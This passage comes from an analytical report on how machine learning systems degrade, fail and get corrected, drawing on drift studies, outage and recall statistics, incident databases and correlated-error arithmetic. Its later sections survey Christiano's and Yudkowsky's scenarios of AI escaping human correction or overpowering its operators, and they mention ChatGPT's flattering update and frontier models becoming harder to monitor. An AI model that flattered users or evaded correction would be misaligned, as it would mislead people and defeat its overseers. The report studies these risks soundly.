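Drift was the main cause of only one of the twelve failures, but gradual decline may be common and attract less attention. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for gradual decline in simulated deployments. They used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 American airports, the next day's price of 11 stocks, patients' waiting times at four clinics, and the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel. They tried four standard types of model on each dataset (linear regression, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks), for a total of 128 pairs of model and dataset.

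In each simulation they trained a model on one year of data and tested it some number of days later. They measured its decline as

relative error = MSE(t₀ + d) / MSE(t₀),

where t₀ is the end of training, d is the model's age in days, and MSE is the average squared difference between the predictions and the right answers. A value of 2 means the squared error has doubled.

Accuracy declined as the model aged in 91% of the model-dataset pairs. Some models got worse slowly, but a neural network trained on weather data stayed accurate for about a year and then failed abruptly, while a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. In other pairs, the typical error stayed low but the errors became more spread out, so an operator who watched only the average could have missed the change. The effect of a patient's age or sex on predicted waiting times could even reverse depending on when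 the model was trained, which matters to cities that check a model for bias only once.

The 91% figure does not mean that nine in ten deployed systems fail. Many operators would retrain their models as they aged, but Vela and colleagues did not. The study covered only numerical predictions, and they give no minimum decline for a pair to count towards the 91%. Airports and stocks make up 26 of the 32 datasets and tend to rise and fall together, so there were fewer than 32 independent tests. For stocks, part of the increase in error could also come from higher prices. A 2% error has a squared error of 4 on a $100 share but 16 on a $200 share.

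However, the study left out datasets with sudden changes. A sample that included shocks like the pandemic would probably have shown larger losses.

Vela and colleagues go further and call ageing a separate phenomenon that drift can trigger but not fully explain. Their evidence is that some models stay accurate on data that ruins others. But the expected squared error of a fixed model f at time t is

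Σ pₜ(x, y) · (f(x) − y)²,

and only the distribution pₜ can change with time. If the error rises by more than chance, the data must have drifted, even if a graph of the outcomes looks steady. It is more accurate to say that models differ greatly in how well they tolerate small drifts. That still supports the study's practical advice to measure a model's errors as often as possible instead of relying on signs of drift.

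### Outages at Google and Microsoft

Many failures of machine learning systems have little to do with machine learning. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience with such systems. They sorted the outages by whether machine learning caused them and whether spreading the work across many computers did, and found that most were not specific to machine learning.

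The published summary gives no counts, but two later accounts give figures. Huyen (2022), in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, lecture notes for a Stanford course, reports that 60 of 96 outages had causes not directly related to machine learning. Typical examples were a scheduler making a mistake and a program combining data from several sources incorrectly. That would leave 36 outages, or 38%, for machine learning. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by another Google engineer, puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30% and the share inherent to distributed systems at 40%. The two accounts may classify causes differently, but in both, machine learning caused a minority of the outages.

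That line is blurry. Huyen notes that a server may crash more often because machine learning needs so much computing power. Sculley and colleagues would also have considered badly combined data a typical problem of learned systems, however it was categorized. Still, the result fits Claude's six faults, which were all outside the model.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a newer study from Microsoft, analysed all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 in a service that runs large language models and some other AI models.

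| Source of the incident | Share |
|---|---|
| The engine that runs the model, mainly timeouts and exhausted resources | 60% |
| Infrastructure, such as faulty machines | 20% |
| Model configuration | 16% |
| Operations, such as releases and alerts | 4% |

Automatic monitors caught 74% of the Microsoft incidents before customers reported them. The builders of the systems in the seven cases did much worse, but the comparison is unfair to them because all 156 Microsoft incidents produced an error code, which software can count. Only about five of the incidents involved invalid outputs, so the sample provides almost no evidence about silent failures such as flattery or biased scores.

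Detection didn't guarantee a quick repair. In May 2025, a quarter of the incidents took longer than about 49 hours to resolve. Over the three months, engineers needed a hotfix for 28% of the incidents, and for 48% they only watched until the problem passed.

Both studies count events that engineers treated as outages or serious incidents. A model that slowly becomes less accurate may never be counted, so machine learning's share of all harmful faults could be larger than its share of outages.

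### Recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, so researchers can calculate what share were later recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with the agency's recall records in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them, or 6.3%. These 60 devices accounted for 182 recall events, of which 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. The study counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, so a single problem can produce several.

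Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the clearance process may overlook early failures. It might, but part of the difference probably comes from timing. A device cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a late recall, so a sample with many new devices will contain a high share of early recalls. The share of devices affected is less alarming, at an estimated 3.4% within one year and 8.2% within five.

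The newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices until August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information about a study missing | 180 | 7.2% |
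| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, but most of that gap disappears when Ren and colleagues adjust for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimate a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with wide uncertainty around both figures. Recalls are more strongly associated with hardware than with the lack of a study, so some may concern electrical or mechanical parts rather than the learned model.

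These studies draw on overlapping data, so they do not confirm each other independently. Ren and colleagues reused the sample from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which had already reported the 43 recalls. Lee and colleagues used a later version of the same FDA list. The list has since grown by more than 40%, to the 1,357 devices counted in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

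A recall rate also differs from a failure rate. Lee and colleagues could not include software updates that makers did not label as recalls. Epic released its first sepsis model without FDA review, so a study of authorised devices would miss that model's failure, one of the best documented in medicine.

### What never becomes public

Nobody writes a postmortem for a model that works well for ten years, and an engineer who rolls back a bad update before anybody complains has little reason to report it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, acknowledges that successful controls are seldom reported. Without reports of these successes, nobody outside a company can calculate what share of its updates fail or how often its monitoring works.

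Companies also choose which failures to explain. Anthropic and OpenAI are prominent among the seven cases largely because they published detailed accounts of their failures. A rival that fixed similar faults without disclosing them would look more reliable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can keep comprehensive records of their own incidents, but outsiders cannot study those records or use them to hold the developers to account. Mandatory reporting will not automatically change this. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EU law does not oblige the authorities that receive incident reports to combine or publish them, and that California's law does not require public disclosure either.

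This selection probably makes repairs look worse than they are, because a fault that returns attracts more attention. If 100 of 1,000 repaired faults return, and half of those become public but only 5% of the others do, the public will hear of 50 faults that returned and 45 that did not. More than half of the known faults will have returned, although the true rate is 10%. The table's four returns among nine failures therefore can't be used to estimate how often repairs fail in general.

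### What incident databases count

Two large public databases collect reports of AI failures. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm.

The totals differ so much partly because incidents are collected and counted differently. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what counts as an incident, including alleged harms and near misses. By 2026, 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of its submissions. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news stories. It processes them in four-day windows, so it may count one event twice if a follow-up article appears a week later.

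Neither total is a failure rate. In simplified form, the number of recorded incidents is

N = E · h · r,

where E is how much people use AI systems, h is the number of harmful incidents per use, and r is the share of incidents that get recorded. If use doubles and an incident becomes one and a half times as likely to be recorded, N triples even though the systems are no more dangerous. The bias can also run the other way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tried to compare incidents with usage, warns that the press may cover individual incidents less as AI becomes routine.

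Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise it as an AI failure and make a record, and the record must reach someone who reports it. The report must then reach the database and be judged within its scope. If a dramatic public failure has a 90% chance of passing each step, 53% of such failures will be recorded. If a slow, diffuse harm has a 50% chance at each step, fewer than 2% will be. Grok's posts about Hitler passed these steps easily, but a welfare recipient in Rotterdam who didn't know that a model had selected her could not have reported it.

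Entries also differ greatly in how many harms they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They judged that the two matching entries for 2024 represented two harms, and that the 12 for 2025 represented between about 10,000 and 110,000. Six of the 12 concerned individual people. The others were safety tests and broader reports, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of harms at least 5,000-fold, but neither increase measures how much more dangerous a conversation had become.

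Incident counts are also a weak basis for comparing companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings and linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Both companies have huge numbers of users and constant press coverage, and the study cautions that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that it counts reported incidents, not distinct failures.

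The databases are still useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody had thought to test for, and they can often provide a lower bound on how much harm has occurred. But collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of these reports as still at an early stage.

Mengesha and colleagues propose checking whether a system is becoming more dangerous by estimating harm and use separately in two periods and comparing how fast each has grown. They recommend giving no answer if experts' plausible range for either harm or use spans more than a factor of 100. Waymo's crash record is unusually easy to analyse this way because the company counts the miles its cars drive.

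## Whether such systems should be entrusted with large-scale decisions

Analysts can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because the company counts the miles they drive. For many larger decisions nobody has such a measure, and for some a mistake may leave no chance to try again. One argument against handing those decisions to learned systems starts from the upkeep that such systems need:

1. A learned system stays acceptable only if somebody keeps correcting it.
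2. Correction works only if errors are visible, unfold slowly enough to stop, are reversible, and lie within somebody's power to fix.
3. Some large-scale decisions lack one or more of these features.
4. Nobody should therefore hand those decisions to learned systems.

### What correction requires

In all seven cases, the operator had to correct, restrict or abandon the system. But these cases drew attention because something went wrong, so they can't show that every system needs correcting. The simulations by Vela and colleagues are a better test, and in them accuracy fell as the model aged in 91% of model-dataset pairs. A model that reads printed postcodes might run for years with little attention, because the relation between the picture and the right answer barely changes. For systems that deal with people, markets or roads, it is sensible to assume by default that they will need correcting.

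Optimists and pessimists about AI largely agree that errors must be visible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control AI much as they control other technologies. But they note that after a transport crash, investigators can usually trace the harm to a product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. By contrast, researchers still disagree about what harm social media feeds cause, and regulators have been slow to act.

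Requiring every harm to be reversible is too strict. Roads, surgery and new medicines cause deaths that nobody can reverse, and most people accept these activities, partly because investigators learn from each death how to prevent others. People must still be able to correct the system after it fails. The number of irreversible harms before the correction also matters, so the speed of correction and the reversibility of harms have to be judged together.

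Operators can also gradually lose the ability to fix a system. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that as AI displaces workers in power grids, transport and communications, people will have fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. Unlike Zillow, which could stop buying houses, a city can't stop supplying water while engineers look for a fault. AI also depends on electricity and communications, so if an AI system that manages a power grid fails, the blackout could shut down the computers that engineers need to repair it. Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards built in now, before changes become too expensive, but they don't conclude that utilities should avoid AI.

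### A million decisions a day

Suppose a system makes n = 1,000,000 decisions a day and each has a probability p = 1% of being wrong. If the errors are independent, so that one error makes no other more likely, the daily total averages n · p = 10,000. Its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies from day to day, is

√(n · p · (1 − p)) = √9,900 ≈ 100.

Almost every day will bring between 9,700 and 10,300 errors.

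Now suppose the system is always right unless a shared fault, such as a bad update, makes every decision wrong. If this has a 1% chance of happening each day, the average is again 10,000 errors a day, but the system makes no errors on most days and a million on a day when the fault occurs.

| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | About 100 | About 99,500 |
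| Errors on most days | About 10,000 | 0 |
| Errors on a bad day | About 10,300 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that a 30-day trial shows no errors | Practically none | 74% |

An operator can plan for independent errors by hiring enough staff to hear 10,000 appeals a day. After one bad day caused by a shared fault, the same staff would need 100 days to hear all the appeals. A month's trial would probably show no errors, although the chance of at least one bad day in a year is 97%.

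Most systems fall somewhere between these extremes. ChatGPT's flattering update reached all users but did not spoil every reply. If any two decisions have a correlation of ρ between their errors, the standard deviation is

√(n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ]).

A correlation of ρ = 0.01 is too weak to notice in a small sample, but with a million decisions a day it raises the standard deviation from 100 to about 10,000. The same correlation would raise the standard deviation only from about 1.0 to 1.4 if there were 100 decisions a day.

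One advantage of shared faults is that a single repair can correct them all. A million errors in one day are also hard to overlook, if somebody can recognise them as errors. Wrongly refusing a million loans would cause an outcry, but setting a million interest rates slightly too high might not.

Organisations that use the same model can also make the same errors. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will reject her once in 100,000 cases. If they all use the same model and cut-off, this will happen once in ten. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a group of employers can make worse hires overall by sharing one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the methods they would otherwise use. This can happen without any sudden shock, because the employers no longer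 correct for each other's mistakes.

Buying models from different suppliers doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial models for text, images and speech. It found that every available model failed on some of the same cases, and that improving a single model rarely helped with them.

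### Predictions about individuals

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to predictive optimization as a class, defining it as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. One example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether an American defendant will reoffend.

In one hypothetical example, a state replaces its minimum driving age with a model of accident risk. Officials expect to license 10% more teenagers and see 15% fewer accidents among them. But the training data contain nobody under 16, and the developers use speeding violations as a proxy for accidents because accidents are rare. Families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who pass think they are safe drivers and take more risks, while those who fail can't appeal effectively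 because nobody can explain the decision.

Wang and colleagues raise seven objections, which they consider inherent in the approach. The seven cases suggest that upkeep could help with some of these objections.

| Objection | What upkeep could do |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Little, because a forecast of who will miss a court date doesn't show whether jail or a reminder would work better |
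| The measured target differs from the real goal | Replace the target, as Epic did with its definition of sepsis |
| The training data differ from live cases | Retrain, if fresh and undistorted outcomes exist |
| Nobody can predict people's lives accurately | Very little |
| Accuracy differs between groups | Sometimes reduce the gap, though Amsterdam's correction failed |
| People cannot effectively contest decisions | Add staff to explain and review them, which uses up some of the savings |
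| People change their behaviour to suit the model | Retrain, until people adapt again |

The first objection is a reply to the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who argued that many policy problems need only a good prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because carrying one doesn't change the weather. Wang and colleagues say they found no real policy problem of this kind. The sepsis alert supports them, since treatment changes the outcome the model predicts.

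"Against Predictive Optimization" reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and examined eight systems in detail. It found at least partial evidence for each of its objections in every system. But it chose the eight because they were particularly consequential, so the result does not show how common the flaws are. Its definition of predictive optimization also seems to cover sepsis alerts, where a better target and local fitting greatly improved the predictions. The paper accepts that how much justification a system needs depends on its use.

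Wang and colleagues would shift the burden of proof from critics, who have so far had to show that such systems do harm, to developers. They would treat each system as illegitimate unless its developer explains how it avoids the flaws. This is reasonable for decisions about jail or welfare, because the people affected can rarely measure a model's errors themselves. Rotterdam could not have met that standard, because it never ran its own script for detecting over-represented groups.

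### Failures that good measurements hide

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described in 2019 how people could lose the ability to correct machine learning systems without a sudden disaster. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. For example, a police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual safety, and a system that reduces reported crime may do so by discouraging reports. For a while, people notice such gaps and improve the measure. As the systems become more complex, people need other automated systems to check them, which are also trained on measurable goals. Wealth and reported satisfaction may keep rising while people lose the ability to steer events, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

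He also described a faster route, in which many automated systems fail together during a war, cyberattack or natural disaster, and society depends on them too much to recover. This is the same problem as the shared fault, on a much larger scale. His median expectation was that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

One objection is that governments and companies pursued flawed targets long before machine learning, and people often noticed and changed them. ChatGPT's flattery partly supports this, since ordinary users exposed it within days, though OpenAI's user trial had missed it. But they could do so because the flattery was blatant. Christiano worries about distortions that no user can recognise from a single reply or decision, and the quick discovery of an obvious fault is little evidence that people would notice those.

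### No second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people would have no chance to recover from the first serious failure of an AI much more capable than they are. They make this case at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky uses the Viking 1 lander as an example of a system whose engineers planned for errors but lost their means of correcting them. NASA's engineers built the lander to accept software updates by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact.

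He also addresses the objection that developers will get many tries along the way. Being able to recover from small mistakes within a project does not make the whole project recoverable, just as a company that can redesign a shoe many times can still go bankrupt. Experience with earlier systems helps, but the conditions that matter may be new. NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was a leak that built up during 11 months of weightless flight, which tests on Earth could not fully reproduce.

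The chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success.

In a list of dangers published by MIRI, Yudkowsky writes that developers can learn from weaker systems but not from an error that kills everybody. He adds that a problem suppressed by a first patch may return in a more capable system. The goblins were a milder case, returning in GPT-5.5, although that model had learned them before OpenAI found the cause.

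The analogies show that a means of correction can fail together with the system it was meant to correct. They do not show how likely this is with AI, which depends on whether developers will build systems capable of killing everybody, whether those systems would do so, and whether earlier failures would give enough warning. None of the seven cases tests these claims directly, because no failure threatened the operator's ability to switch the system off. In two of them, though, the fault also affected the means of detecting it. OpenAI judged its update using the same kind of ratings it had trained the model on, and hospitals may retrain a sepsis model on outcomes that the alert has already changed.

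### People also err, and are harder to patch

Even when a system's errors would be hard to detect and reverse, people should not necessarily make the decision instead, because their errors may be just as hidden and irreversible. Sendhil Mullainathan argued in a 2019 article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, that bias is easier to correct in algorithms. Researchers can measure a model's bias by giving it thousands of records that differ in only one respect, and then change the model everywhere at once, which is impossible with thousands of managers or judges.

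Wang and colleagues concede that officials often write fixed rules without a precise goal, leave out relevant facts and never test whether the rules work. They also point out that simple formulas, which staff can apply by hand, have matched machine learning in a range of tasks. Flu Trends was less accurate than an even simpler rule, which predicts that this week's figure will equal the last one published.

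Models are easier to test than caseworkers, but they can still be hard to repair. Neither of the two Dutch cities managed to remove the bias from its model, and Amsterdam's return to caseworkers did not remove the caseworkers' own bias.

Colleagues share training, rules and prejudices, so their errors are partly correlated, but usually less so than the errors of a single model. A caseworker can also notice that an applicant's situation makes no sense and ask a colleague about it. People can refuse an order or testify about a mistake. These abilities are advantages only where institutions let staff use them.

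Before handing a decision to a machine learning system, a city or hospital should ask whether doing so would remove an existing way to correct mistakes, and whether the gain in accuracy is worth that loss. Replacing a careless and unaccountable official with a well-monitored model could be an improvement, but replacing a thousand officials with one model that nobody can check would usually be a mistake, even if the model's average error rate were lower.

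### The case for normal technology and gradual release

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the choice between trusting a system completely and having a person approve everything it does, and they list many controls in between. Monitors can call in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. A fail-safe puts it into a safe state when it malfunctions. Designers can also limit what a system has access to and make its actions reversible. Several of these measures create the features that correction requires, so a decision that lacks those features now could gain them later.

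They also expect adoption to be slow where errors can do serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand the driving that produced data for improving the cars. The general argument for gradual release is that a developer who starts small can find faults while they do little harm, and regulators and users have time to adapt. OpenAI calls its own version of this policy "iterative deployment".

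Gradual release works best when faults in a small trial resemble those at full scale. Waymo's school bus fault was so rare that a trial on 1% of its cars would probably have missed it. Other faults, such as people gaming scores or many trading models interacting, appear only once a system is widely used. Yudkowsky objects that a system able to overpower its operators may behave differently from every weaker version they tested.

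Narayanan and Kapoor think this last danger is remote because they do not expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. As a test, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie on a broader set of questions from May to August 2026. That is consistent with the prediction, but the professionals had been far ahead in 2025.

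They acknowledge that if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could cause catastrophic loss of data. They consider such concentration of control a bigger problem than the accident itself, and their view is supported by the fact that a single fault in a shared agent could affect every device it controls.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They want institutions to reform, and they call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, the most neglected defence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that efforts to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands depend on a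 single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

Resilience is a good answer to failures that society can recover from, but not to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which nobody is left to recover. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether that scenario is plausible, and much less about what to do with a welfare model or a robotaxi.

### Human approval and the strike on Minab

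Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that requiring a person to approve each decision works in general, even if it seems an obvious safeguard for irreversible acts. They argue that the person often approves decisions without scrutinizing them. Their analysis excludes military AI, but a strike in Iran has raised the same question there.

In the Iran war that began on February 28, 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale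 Imagery* (2026).

The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, 2026).

There is too little public evidence to say how much AI contributed. If outdated intelligence was the cause, people could have made the same mistake without AI. Speed may still have mattered, since a thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Ten officers working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each target, but the number of people who reviewed them is not public. No later correction could help the children. Outsiders also cannot use an investigation to help prevent another such strike if its findings stay secret.

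### Whether AI can do the upkeep

If people are too slow to find and repair faults, AI might do it instead. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents reduced all ten of the measurable faults they worked on in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

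This is strong evidence that AI can help once somebody has found a fault and a way to measure it. In several of the seven cases, such as ChatGPT's flattery, finding and measuring the fault was the hard part.

Judging which work is worth doing seems harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Kapoor and colleagues see a similar gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents.

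Finding faults faster can also create new ones. In November 2026, outages hit Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the outages to badly installed security patches. AI had been finding software flaws so quickly that engineers were rushing to fix them before attackers could use them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors for this work, on top of 3,000 of its own staff.

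The link is disputed. In *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs*, Kitson (2026) describes a Reuters report in which US officials called the incidents unrelated, though Secretary of State Marco Rubio noted that security updates can cause temporary instability. Both accounts could be right, because companies under the same pressure can make separate mistakes.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, almost 20 times as many as a year before. If each fix has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something, a company that installs 60 fixes has a 6% chance of at least one breakage. A company that installs 1,200 has a 70% chance, even if its engineers are just as careful with each one.

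Delaying fixes is also risky, because engineers can't reliably tell in advance which flaws attackers will exploit. Kitson reports that of the 100,000 flaws publicly documented in 2026, attackers had exploited more than 1,300, so most fixes could have waited for proper testing. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects the flood of patches to peak and then subside as companies repair the underlying problems. AI could also help test the fixes, which would reduce the current backlog in testing.

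An AI that repairs other AI systems also needs supervision, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A second AI is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes. Dung and Mai make this point about layers of safeguards in general, whose value depends on how correlated their failures are. If 10% of repairs are faulty and an independent reviewer misses 10% of those, 1% of all repairs are faulty and undetected. That figure could be close to 10% if the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the repairs and misses the same faults.
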